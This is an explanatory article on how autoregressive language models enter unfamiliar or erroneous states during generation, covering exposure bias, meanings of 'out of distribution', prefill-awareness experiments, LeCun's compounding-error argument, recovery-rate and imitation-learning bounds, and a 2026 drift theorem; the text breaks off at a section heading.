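# Out-of-distribution states in autoregressive generation, and whether models can detect and escape them

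## How a model's output becomes its input, and what an unfamiliar state is

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time, adding each piece to the text from which it computes the next. Statisticians call a process that depends on its own past values autoregressive, and almost all the models behind today's chatbots and coding agents work this way. Such a model can therefore produce a context unlike any that its training covered, such as a calculation that rests on a wrong number or a paragraph that has begun to repeat. People can also create such a context by editing what the model has written. Researchers call these contexts out-of-distribution, a machine learning term for inputs that differ from the training data, though they mean several different things by it. How models behave in these contexts matters in practice because an agent on a long task reads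 mostly text it wrote itself, and many safety evaluations insert text into a model's replies.

### One token at a time

Models handle text in tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary: a common word, a fragment of a rare one, a punctuation mark. The *prefix* is all the text a model has in front of it when it chooses the next token, including the user's prompt and everything the model has written so far. For a given prefix the model computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The probability of a whole text x₁, …, xₙ is the product of these:

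p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds exactly for any distribution over texts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, read it as a series of decisions. The prefix is a state, the next token is an action, and the model is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. Choosing a token adds it to the prefix, which creates a new state. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, uses the same definition and stresses that the state is the full context, not an internal activation or a single position in the text. Two copies of a model with identical prefixes are therefore in the same state, whoever wrote the words.

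Which token comes out depends on the decoding method as well as the probabilities. Suppose the prefix is "She drank a cup of" and the only possible next tokens are "tea" with probability 0.7, "coffee" with 0.2 and "soup" with 0.1. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, "tea". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "soup" about one time in ten. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities before the draw by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities sharpen to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they flatten to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Ordinary generation cannot delete a token, so if "soup" is drawn, it stays in the prefix and the model can only add more words, such as "or rather tea".

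Two quantities describe such a prediction. *Surprise* is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and in the example "tea" has a surprise of 0.36 nats, "coffee" 1.61 and "soup" 2.30. *Entropy* is the average surprise the model should expect, with each token weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v) = 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.80 nats

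Three equally likely tokens would give an entropy of 1.10 nats, the maximum for a vocabulary of three, and probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would give 0.11. Low entropy means a confident prediction, which may still be wrong. A model that puts 0.98 on a wrong digit has low entropy before the digit appears and a surprise of only 0.02 nats afterwards.

### Which prefixes training covers

In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability it assigns to existing documents. The model predicts each token from the tokens that precede it in the document. If it puts most of its probability on "soup" where the author wrote "tea", training penalises the prediction, but the model still predicts the next token from a prefix containing "tea". This procedure is called teacher forcing, which *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024)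 traces to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. During generation there is no document to draw the prefix from, so if the model samples "soup", that word stays in the prefix for later predictions.

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described how an early mistake in the image-captioning and speech systems of the time becomes input, after which the model may be in a part of the state space that training never reached. Later the same year, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the term *exposure bias* for the mismatch between training, where a model sees only words from the data, and generation, where it sees words from its own predictions. The worry is older than language models. Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration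 to Exposure Bias*, find it in a 1989 paper by Pomerleau on self-driving vehicles, where a network that learned from an expert driver could fail to recover once a mistake took it somewhere the expert rarely went. Both 2015 papers predicted that errors would accumulate quickly, but later evidence for this has been mixed.

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, objected to the way the problem was posed. Teacher forcing follows from maximising the likelihood of the training texts, because the chain rule splits their log-probability into a sum of terms that each depend on a true prefix. A model with enough capacity could match the training distribution exactly by this method, and its own prefixes would then be distributed like the training prefixes. Schmidt concluded that exposure bias is a failure of generalisation, judged by some standard other than likelihood that critics usually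 leave unstated. The mismatch remains in practice, because real models fall short of that limit and their errors enter their prefixes. But the argument implies that whether training contained an unfamiliar prefix matters less than whether what the model learned carries over to it.

Current assistants also go through *post-training*, several stages that change the mix of prefixes. Supervised fine-tuning continues teacher forcing on demonstrations of good answers, so the prefixes still come from someone else. Preference training adjusts the model to favour the better of two answers, and in its common offline form both answers come from a fixed collection. In reinforcement learning, the model writes complete answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely, so the prefixes are the model's own, including bad ones. Text generated by the current model is called *on-policy*,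 and all other text is *off-policy*. Zhao and colleagues count even replayed text from an earlier version of the same model as off-policy.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares off-policy training to watching a grandmaster play chess. The moves are excellent, but they come in positions a novice will rarely reach. The post compares reinforcement learning to playing without a coach, where the player gets one result per game and isn't told which move lost it. On-policy distillation combines the two by having a small "student" model write the text while a stronger "teacher" model grades each token.

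Nie ran a small test of whether the source of the prefixes itself matters. Nie first damaged a model of 0.6 billion parameters with deliberately heavy supervised fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics. Its score on that task fell from 44.8% to 42.0%, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 43.6% to 36.4%. Nie then used the damaged model as a teacher, having it continue prefixes that a student had written. The student scored 46.6% in mathematics and 43.0% in general knowledge, better than its teacher on both. In a variant where the teacher supplied only a single next-token distribution at each point, the mathematics score fell to 4%, so learning from one's own prefixes does not guarantee good results. The test used one tiny model and one target task, so it illustrates the effect but does not establish a general rule. Still, exposure bias as Bengio and Ranzato described it fits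 pretraining and supervised fine-tuning much better than it fits a model that has since done extensive reinforcement learning on its own mistakes.

### Why novelty cannot be the definition

Absence from the training data is not a workable definition of an unfamiliar prefix, because hardly any long prefix occurs there. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, indexed the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens, and searched it for sequences from human-written documents that postdate its collection. They found that 98% of the ten-token sequences and 100% of the hundred-token sequences were absent from the corpus. On average, the longest sequence ending at a given position in the documents that also occurred in the Pile was under five tokens long.

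Text from a model that had trained on the Pile was slightly less novel, at 93% and 99%, and the long matches included software licences and boilerplate code. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) had already reported, for smaller models, that generated sequences of more than six words are almost always new. Results for more recent corpora are similar. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), prompts from outside the training data matched it in spans of 6.5 to 8 tokens on average, and never more than 49.

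The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length. Merrill and colleagues assume that nine tokens in ten carry at least 1.8 bits of uncertainty, about 1.25 nats. At that rate, 23 tokens allow more than a hundred billion continuations, which is roughly the size of the corpus, so almost every sequence of that length or longer should be new. If exact novelty were the standard, every conversation would leave the training distribution within a sentence or two, and a bedtime story would be as unfamiliar as random typing.

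A usable definition has to measure how closely a text resembles the training data, rather than check whether that exact string occurred there. One candidate measure is average surprise per token. It has to be an average because the total probability of any long text is tiny. A hundred tokens at an ordinary 1 nat each have a joint probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Chiang and Chen used hidden states instead (a hidden state is the vector of activations at one layer and one position). For each one, they counted how many hidden states from real text, at the same layer and a nearby position, lay within a fixed distance, and they treated a state with few neighbours as unseen. Both methods depend on an arbitrary choice, of which model supplies the probabilities in the first and of the distance in the second. "Improbable under the training data" therefore always means improbable under some model of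 that data.

### Four meanings of "out of distribution"

Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that loose use of the term lets people believe they have made progress on unfamiliar data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases, so they distinguish four types of shifted dataset. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) instead distinguishes two kinds of shift for text classifiers, a change of background (book reviews in place of film reviews) and a change of meaning (a category absent from training). Any such scheme is hard to apply to language, partly because, according to *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), it is difficult to say what the natural distribution of language is. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a character-level model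 from scratch on synthetic children's stories that should contain no typing errors, then introducing typing errors, so that it is certain which inputs are out of distribution.

These distinctions concern datasets and inputs. People use "out of distribution" in at least four senses when describing text that a model is still writing.

The literal sense is that the prefix is *improbable*: text like it would rarely turn up in the training data.

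A prefix can also be *off-policy*, meaning that this particular model would not have written it. Such a prefix usually comes from a *prefill*, which is text that someone else places at the start of a model's reply, or inside it, and that the model must continue as if it were its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) give a harmless example in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, where a model that consistently prefers indie games to blockbusters is given an answer that begins with praise of blockbusters. They inserted such text in the model's reasoning, in the first 25 or so words of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn.

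In a third usage, the prefix is *erroneous*, meaning it contains a mistake that will cause the task to fail unless later text corrects it. Unlike the other two senses, this one applies only when there is a task.

Lastly, a prefix can be *degenerate*, meaning it has settled into a pattern, such as a loop, that has high probability under the model. Schmidt cites the finding that neural models assign substantial probability to repetitions of strings like "I dont know", which any reader would reject.

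The senses overlap often enough to pass for one, but the following cases pull them apart.

| Prefix | Improbable | Off-policy | Erroneous | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent paragraph by another model | no | yes | no | no |
| The model's own confident arithmetic slip | barely | no | yes | no |
| Random string that someone inserted | yes | yes | only if a task depends on it | no |
| One sentence fifty times over | as a document, yes; token by token, no | depends on who wrote it | usually, since the task has stalled | yes |
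| Rare but correct proof step | yes | depends on who wrote it | no | no |

The fluent paragraph looks like the mildest case. It is off-policy because the model didn't write it, but whether that makes any difference to the model has to be measured. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) had five models answer the same 20 prompts and measured each model's entropy as it read all the answers. Each of the five predicted its own answers more confidently than the others', even when the answers sounded alike. The difference was essentially absent among models of around 2 billion parameters.

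The origin of a token is also not always visible in the text. If a person inserts the same words the model would have produced, the prefix and the state are the same, so no computation on the state can reveal the insertion. A model that samples at temperature 1 will also occasionally write a token to which it gave a probability of 1%. That token is on-policy because the model sampled it, but its content is atypical. These cases are why two entries in the table have no fixed answer.

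A model working out 17 × 24 may write 418 instead of 408 and carry on. The wrong digit hardly changes the average surprise of the prefix, and everything after it may be correct arithmetic on the wrong number. Thinking Machines gives a real example in which a student model treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for melting. When the teacher model graded the student's tokens, it heavily penalized those that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the preceding text. The student's own probabilities may be even less useful for detecting such errors. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) compared a small student with a larger teacher on flawed text that the student had written, and found that the student was consistently more confident than the teacher in the tokens the student had chosen.

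A surprising proof step may be the best line in the argument, so a detector that flags high surprise would flag that step and miss the 418 slip, which was not surprising. It would also miss repetition, because each further round of a loop becomes easier to predict.

Papers often shift between these senses. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes how a fine-tuned model, conditioning on its own history, moves into out-of-distribution regions where its behaviour inevitably degenerates into hallucination. This account goes from on-policy text to improbable text to erroneous text, and each step needs its own evidence. Much of what a model writes is ordinary, and the arithmetic example shows that a prefix can be wrong without being unusual.

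### Detecting, reporting and recovering

The phrase "the model noticed" can refer to three abilities that experimenters can measure separately. A model *detects* a bad state if some quantity in its activations or next-token probabilities reliably differs between prefixes in that state and prefixes outside it. It *reports* the state if it correctly states that something is wrong, and does not say so when nothing is. It *recovers* if the text that follows becomes good again.

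A researcher may be able to read a signal from a model's activations even if it has no effect on the output, so detection has a weaker form, in which the signal is only readable, and a stronger form, in which it also affects what the model does. *Activation steering* can distinguish the two. The experimenter adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activations while it generates. Researchers usually do this to push the output towards some concept, but here it tests whether changing a signal changes the behaviour. Asvin G. and Lindsey could read a model's entropy from its activations, yet steering along that signal barely changed the entropy of the output. An internal signal for how surprising the latest token was did have a causal effect. Steering also creates an exception to the rule that the prefix is the whole state, because models store activations from earlier tokens for reuse,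 and after steering those stored values can differ from anything the words alone would have produced.

A model can detect an unfamiliar state without reporting it. In the entropy experiments, the models' predictions became less confident on other models' text even though nobody had asked them about it. When asked directly, models could also say that someone had prefilled their response, but Asvin G. and Lindsey traced this answer to a different mechanism, which became active only just before the model had to answer.

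Reporting and recovery can also occur separately. Wang and colleagues took Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, and inserted text that argued against its usual preferences. They recorded whether the model returned to its usual answer and whether, when asked a follow-up question, it said that some of the text was not its own. They call the second measure detection, but here it counts as a report. When the text was inserted at the start of the answer, in 28% of trials the model followed it but later said it was not its own. When the text was inserted as a fabricated earlier turn, in 28% of trials the model returned to its usual answer but accepted the inserted text as its own. Returning to a preference about video games is only a proxy for recovery, since there was no mistake to repair, but reporting and recovery clearly need separate scores.

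A model can recover from an unfamiliar state without being able to report it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, gave a model trained only on Wikipedia articles a prefix of 120 words drawn uniformly at random from its vocabulary. The continuation had recognisable grammar but only partly made sense. It read somewhat like a news item, about a politician who had died of "mild cancer of the left foot". The model had no training in conversation and could not have answered a question about its state. It may not have needed to detect anything either, because a predictor that relies heavily on the most recent words would move back towards prose as ordinary words accumulated.

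A model can also give a report that isn't based on any detection. Wang and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 transcripts of software-repair tasks, some its own and some from other models, and asked whether the work was its own. It answered "not me" almost every time, including for most of its own successful repairs.

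## Do errors compound? The argument and the mathematics of recovery

If a model could never recover from a bad state, it would fail at almost any sufficiently long text, however rarely it made mistakes. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this reasoning to argue that autoregressive language models are "doomed". Whether his conclusion follows depends mostly on how often models recover from bad states.

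### LeCun's argument

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, pictured all possible texts as a tree in which each new token chooses a branch. The correct answers to a question form a much smaller tree inside it. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the text out of the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens is correct only if every token stays inside, so

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

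The slide gives little more than this. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) states the formula's three assumptions: e is the same at every position, errors at different positions are independent, and a text that has left the smaller tree never returns to it.

If e is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and an answer of 1,000 tokens has a chance of about one in 23,000. Miranda describes this decay with a half-life of roughly ln 2 / e, which is about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and 700 at 0.1%. For a 1,000-token answer to be correct nine times in ten, e would have to be about one in ten thousand. For an agent's transcript of 100,000 tokens, it would have to be about one in a million. Better training lowers e, but halving e only doubles the length at which an answer has a given chance of being correct, which is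 why LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on his slide.

LeCun has qualified the argument. In an interview the same month (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called independence "a very strong assumption". By September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slides carried the same formula with the words "assuming independence of errors" added. Fridman asked whether there might be a gravitational pull towards the truth, since most training text is presumably true, and LeCun said no. He argued that fine-tuning can cover perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that the remaining prompts are far too many to cover, and a model may produce nonsense on them. His examples included a prompt containing a random string of characters and an English question with a few words swapped for their equivalents in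 another language.

### Objections to the premises

The error rate does not have to be constant for a formula of this type to hold. The chain rule gives an exact version,

P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

where eₜ is the chance of leaving at step t, given that everything before it was correct. When the eₜ are small, this is close to exp(−(e₁ + … + eₙ)), so what matters is how fast the sum grows with length. If every token carries the same risk, LeCun's formula comes back. If the early tokens settle the approach and the later ones mostly follow from it, the risk might fall as 0.01/t. The sum over 1,000 tokens is then only 0.075, and the answer is correct with probability 0.93. Many tokens in real text merely finish a word or close a bracket, but a long proof keeps requiring new decisions, so the sum probably grows at different speeds for different tasks.

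The assumption that errors are independent matters more than LeCun's passing mention of it suggests. Errors often have a common cause, such as a misread question. Suppose the per-token error rate e is 0 on 80% of prompts, a figure taken from LeCun, and 0.05 on the other 20%. The average error rate is still 0.01, but 80% of 1,000-token answers are now correct, compared with one in 23,000 if errors were independent, because the errors are concentrated in the same texts. For the unusual questions in the other 20%, even a 100-token answer is correct with probability only 0.006. Experiments have also measured self-conditioning, where one error makes the next more likely. This doesn't change the formula, which counts an answer as wrong from its first error, so self-conditioning matters only if a text can recover from an error.

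Most critics have disputed the premise that a model cannot recover from an error. A 2023 reply, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, argued that a model only needs to have learned to correct small deviations, because a mistake corrected at once never grows into a large one. The essay described this argument as suggestive and expressed uncertainty about how far it applied to real models. A commenter under the essay went further and called LeCun "trivially wrong". A model that reasons in writing can put down a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. This disproves the claim that errors can only accumulate, but it doesn't show how often models recover.

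Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a correct answer. Take again the model that writes 418 for 17 × 24. If a correct answer can't contain any false statements, nothing the model writes later can fix the error. This is the case for a formal proof that a checker reads from top to bottom. If a correct answer only has to end with 408, the model can still reach one, for instance by checking the multiplication. Under this looser definition, hardly any token takes the text out of LeCun's smaller tree, because the model could always write a correction. The formula has no term for whether it does.

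Another commenter defended LeCun's conclusion without assuming that a model can't recover from an error. The commenter argued that the model's next-token distribution differs slightly from the human one. If the model's tokens are on average more surprising than human tokens under the human distribution, the difference adds up, and long generated texts become exponentially less probable than human texts of the same length. The model must then generalise further and further from what it learned.

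Suppose the original probabilities in the previous section's drinks example hold at every step of real text, which then averages 0.80 nats per token. A model that samples at temperature 2 produces text averaging 1.09 nats, and after 100 tokens its typical output is trillions of times less probable than typical real text. At temperature 0.5 the average is 0.49 nats, so the output is more probable than real text, and the commenter was wrong to assume that the difference is always positive. The essay's author objected instead that small differences between two distributions always multiply over many tokens, and that readers care whether each continuation makes sense given what came before. LeCun's formula is about erroneous prefixes, but the commenter's argument is about improbable ones, which can be free of mistakes even if nobody would ever have written them.

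### A model with a way back

The simplest way to drop the premise of no return is to add a second number. Miranda suggests a chain with two states, on course and off course, as the rival to LeCun's formula. At each step a text that is on course goes wrong with probability e, and a text that is off course returns with probability r, the *recovery rate*. Let cₙ be the probability of being on course after n steps, starting from c₀ = 1. A text is on course at the next step if it was on course and stayed there, or was off course and returned:

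cₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)cₙ + r(1 − cₙ) = r + (1 − e − r)cₙ

This has one resting point, the value c* that a further step leaves unchanged. Setting c* = r + (1 − e − r)c* gives c* = r/(e + r). Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the distance to the resting point shrinks by the same factor at every step:

cₙ₊₁ − c* = (1 − e − r)(cₙ − c*)

Since the starting distance is 1 − c* = e/(e + r), the share on course after n steps is

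cₙ = r/(e + r) + (e/(e + r))(1 − e − r)ⁿ

When the recovery rate r is 0, the first term vanishes, leaving LeCun's (1 − e)ⁿ. The curve levels off above zero for any constant r greater than 0. The table keeps e at 0.01 and varies only r.

| Recovery rate r | On course after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
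| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

These values of e and r are round numbers chosen for illustration, not experimental results. At r = 0.1, the text still goes wrong about nine times in 1,000 steps, but it stays off course for only about ten steps each time. The long-run share of steps spent off course depends only on the ratio of r to e, so doubling the recovery rate reduces it as much as halving the error rate. A tiny recovery rate makes very little difference at 100 steps and still leaves the text off course most of the time at 1,000.

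The share on course is the right measure when only the current state of the work counts, such as the last line of a calculation. If every token has to be right, the relevant figure is still LeCun's (1 − e)ⁿ. The recovery model also does not specify why a text recovers. A text may return to course because the language model detected the error, or because later text did not use the wrong statement.

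Miranda proposes fitting both curves to data on success at different lengths, using models paired with a verifier such as the checker of the proof language Lean. If the two-state curve fits better, the algebra of (1 − e)ⁿ is still valid, but it does not describe these systems. A good fit would not show that the model can recover on its own, though, because the verifier detects the errors and software discards the bad step and samples again.

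### If recovery becomes harder with time

A constant r means that an error is as easy to recover from after 500 tokens as after one. That may be optimistic, because the longer a text stays off course, the more of its prefix depends on the error. Repetition loops, which a later section covers, may be nearly impossible to escape.

Suppose instead that the recovery rate halves with every step spent off course: rₖ = 0.1 × 0.5ᵏ, where k = 0 is the first chance to return. The probability of never returning is the product of the chances of staying off course at every step:

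0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

The model still recovers from about 19% of errors, nearly always within four tokens, and never recovers from the rest. A text on course therefore suffers a permanent error with probability of about 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.0081 per step, which gives LeCun's formula with a slightly smaller e. After 1,000 steps, the share of texts on course is about 0.0003, compared with 0.91 when the recovery rate stayed at its starting value of 0.1.

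If no recovery rate equals 1, some errors are permanent exactly when the rates r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … add up to a finite total. Rates that start at 0.1 and halve with each token add up to 0.2, so some errors are permanent. Rates that fall more slowly, such as 0.1, 0.1/2, 0.1/3, …, have no finite total, so a text that could continue forever would be sure to recover. In practice, this slow recovery may be hard to distinguish from permanent error, because 47% of texts would still be off course after 1,000 tokens.

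These models are also illustrative, but they turn the question of whether a language model can escape into a measurable one about how r changes with time off course. An experimenter can plant an error, let the language model continue, and count at each later token what share of the texts still off course come back.

Such a curve can fall even if no single error becomes harder to recover from. Suppose a model recovers from half of all errors at a constant rate of 0.2 per step and never recovers from the other half. The average recovery rate starts at 0.10. After ten steps, the model has recovered from most of the easy errors, and the average rate among the remaining texts is 0.02. To show that time off course itself makes recovery harder, an experimenter has to compare recovery from the same error after different lengths of time.

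### What imitation learning found

Robotics researchers had worked on the same problem for years under the name imitation learning, where a learner trains on recordings of an expert to reproduce the expert's decisions. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the learner predicts the expert's action in each situation the expert encountered. Teacher forcing is behaviour cloning on tokens, with the writers of the training documents as the experts.

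Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's errors compound, and that the bound on their cost grows with the square of the task's length. A simplified version of the reasoning runs as follows. In situations the expert reaches, the learner errs with probability e. After its first error it may be somewhere the recordings never covered and do everything wrong from then on, at a cost of 1 per step. An error at the first of n steps can thus cost n, an error at the second n − 1, and so on:

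e × (n + (n − 1) + … + 1) = e × n(n + 1)/2

Papers usually write the total error from compounding as order εT², where ε is the error rate and T is the number of steps. This is a worst case, but it can occur. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that Ross and Bagnell found an example with only three states.

Ross and Bagnell's quadratic result and LeCun's exponential both assume no return, but they measure different things. LeCun calculates the share of texts with no errors, while Ross and Bagnell add up the penalties for all the bad steps. With e = 0.001 and no return, the two-state chain gives an average of 4.9 bad steps in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of bad steps. With r = 0.1, the averages are 0.9 and 1.9, so growth is roughly linear. Quadratic growth can't continue indefinitely,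 because the number of bad steps can't exceed the length of the task.

Ross and Bagnell proposed two methods that train the learner over several rounds of interaction. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced their better-known successor, DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. DAgger lets the current learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, adds those answers to the training data, retrains on everything collected so far, and repeats. The training data then includes the learner's own bad situations and the expert's way out of them. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in the video game Super Tux Kart, where the expert was a person, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program. On-policy distillation applies much the same idea to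 language models, with the teacher model as the expert.

DAgger's total loss grows linearly with the length of the task only if mistakes can be recovered from. Foster and colleagues define a recoverability parameter, μ, as the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A wrong digit in a draft has a small μ because a competent writer can fix it in the next line, while deleting the only copy of a file has a large one. If μ stays small however long the task is, DAgger's loss is of order μ times the length. If one action can ruin everything that follows, μ may be as large as the length itself, and the loss can grow quadratically. μ describes the task and the expert, while r describes the learner, so a learner that has seen only flawless examples may be unable to recover even when the task makes recovery easy.

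Correction data can be expensive to collect. *Contra LeCun* quotes a summary of LeCun's argument by a forum user, Razied, who thought that a language equivalent of DAgger would need a collection of model mistakes and human corrections many times larger than the internet. Reinforcement learning avoids the expense of written corrections by using scores instead.

### A bound that does not depend on length

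Foster and colleagues asked whether error grows quadratically with sequence length because of imitation itself or because of how earlier analyses measured training error. Those analyses used the number of wrong actions, whereas language models train on log loss, the sum of the negative log probabilities they assign to the expert's tokens. By the chain rule, this sum is the negative log probability of the whole sequence, so minimising it fits a distribution over whole sequences, and each demonstration counts as one sample, whatever its length.

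Let m be the number of demonstrations, |Π| the number of candidate models from which training can choose, and δ the probability with which the guarantee may fail. Foster and colleagues prove that

D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / m

Here D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's distribution over whole sequences and the expert's. To compute it, one takes the square roots of each sequence's two probabilities, squares their difference, and sums over all sequences. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no sequence in common.

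The bound does not include sequence length. With a million candidate models, 100,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, D² is at most 0.00037 and D is at most 0.019. The probability of any event differs by at most D between the two distributions, so if 95% of the expert's complete answers are correct, at least 93% of the learner's are too, whether the answers are 100 tokens long or 10,000. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove a tighter bound, which limits the loss to 0.0015 in this example.

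The formula (1 − e)ⁿ still holds, but e need not stay fixed as n grows. Longer demonstrations contain more tokens to learn from, so if the model uses the same parameters at every position, its error rate per token can fall as sequences get longer. The chance of any error in a whole sequence then stays bounded.

The proof for a predictable expert depends on whether the learner and expert ever diverge. Until they do, they visit the same states, so it doesn't matter whose states we count. The proof doesn't depend on what the learner does afterwards. The guarantee would hold even for a learner with a recovery rate of zero, because it works by making errors rare.

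Its main assumption is *realisability*, which means that one of the candidate models matches the expert exactly. For a language model, some setting of the parameters would have to reproduce the distribution of the training texts, which is the ideal limit that Schmidt's objection to exposure bias also relied on. Foster and colleagues show that if even the best candidate errs at some small rate per step, the usual guarantee for behaviour cloning again contains that rate multiplied by the sequence length. A bound that doesn't depend on length still holds if some candidate is close to the expert on whole sequences, but assuming this is nearly the same as assuming that errors don't compound.

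Several further conditions matter for language:

- The set of candidates must not grow much with length. This is reasonable for a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, which uses the same parameters at every position.
- The score for a whole sequence must have a fixed range. If every step earns its own reward, the loss grows linearly with length for a predictable expert. For an expert that acts at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length.
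- The learner must generate under the conditions of the demonstrations, with similar prompts and similar lengths. If someone inserts a prefill that the expert would never have written, the bound gives no guarantee about what follows.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on four tasks, giving the learner the same network architecture as the expert so that realisability held. Making the task longer did not noticeably increase the learner's loss in a simulated walking task or in the Atari game Beamrider, and increased it only mildly in a car-racing game. In the fourth task, which required closing a string of open brackets in the right order, the loss rose with length. They attribute this rise to the expert's network, which had to be more complex to handle longer strings. Only the bracket task involved generating text, and their explanation for its result concerns the assumption that is hardest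 to justify for real language.

Foster and colleagues prove that, under realisability and with shared parameters, no method that consults the expert during training is better in general than plain log-loss training. But they also give an example, which they call somewhat contrived, where learning to fix a mistake is much easier than learning to avoid it. In this two-step task, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but the second step can repair any mistake. DAgger learns the repair from a few rounds, while a learner that sees only recordings of the expert needs more of them as the first action becomes more complex.

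To control a robot with a transformer, engineers round its continuous movements to a finite set of tokens, which introduces an error at every step that more data cannot remove. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that the effect of this error grows only polynomially with the length of the task, rather than exponentially, if the policies are smooth and the robot's dynamics are stable. In one form of stability, the influence of a deviation shrinks by a constant factor at each step. If that factor is 0.9, the deviation's total effect is at most ten times its initial effect, however long the task lasts. This recovery comes from the physical system, and text has no obvious equivalent, since a wrong sentence stays in the prefix until the context moves past it.

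### The drift result of 2026

A theorem from July 2026 appears to restore LeCun's conclusion. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) measures how far a generated text is from a reference answer and counts the text as acceptable if that distance stays within a tolerance. *Drift* is the distance that has built up so far. More drift leaves less tolerance for later errors, so failure at the next step becomes more likely.

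Majumdar assumes that at every step while the text is still acceptable, the next token has a probability of at least ε of breaking the tolerance on its own. The chance that a text of L tokens is acceptable is then at most e^(−εL), and accumulated drift lowers it further. For ε = 0.01, the upper bound is 0.37 at 100 tokens and 0.000045 at 1,000, nearly the same as LeCun's numbers. Unlike the original argument, the theorem requires neither independent errors nor a constant error rate.

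Majumdar's result assumes, but does not prove, that later tokens cannot undo an earlier error. Majumdar calls this condition monotonicity, meaning that adding tokens to two texts never brings them closer together. Under this assumption, a text in which 418 is later corrected to 408 would remain as far from the reference as it was before the correction. The result shows what happens to a generator that cannot recover, but it is not evidence that language models cannot recover.

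The floor ε also needs justification. Majumdar attributes it to the ambiguity of the task, since a prompt for a poem allows many continuations and the model cannot predict which one the reference contains. A good poem may then count as a failure because it differs from the reference. Arithmetic has no such ambiguity, and if ε can be zero, the bound is trivial.

Majumdar also argues that code should suffer less from drift than poetry, because a line of code depends mostly on nearby lines while a word in a poem may depend on the whole. The supporting proposition gives a one-sided bound on the extra penalty from drift in each case. The factor is at least e^(−c₁L) for code and at most 2e^(−c₂L) for poetry, where c₁ and c₂ are unspecified positive constants. Both expressions shrink exponentially, so the bounds favor code only if c₁ is small enough compared with c₂, which the proposition does not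 establish. Majumdar's measurements on five public datasets show more local dependence in code and mathematics than in news summaries and stories, but they cover only 32 tokens, which is too short to show how distant parts of a long text depend on each other.

Majumdar also considers a perfect verifier that inspects the text from time to time and replaces a bad prefix with a good one. Drift then builds up only until the next inspection. The verifier makes possible the recovery that monotonicity had ruled out. This approach suits code, where syntax and type errors show up close to where they occur. A poem has no such checkpoints, because whether a line works may depend on lines the model has not written yet.

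## What experiments show about drift in ordinary generation

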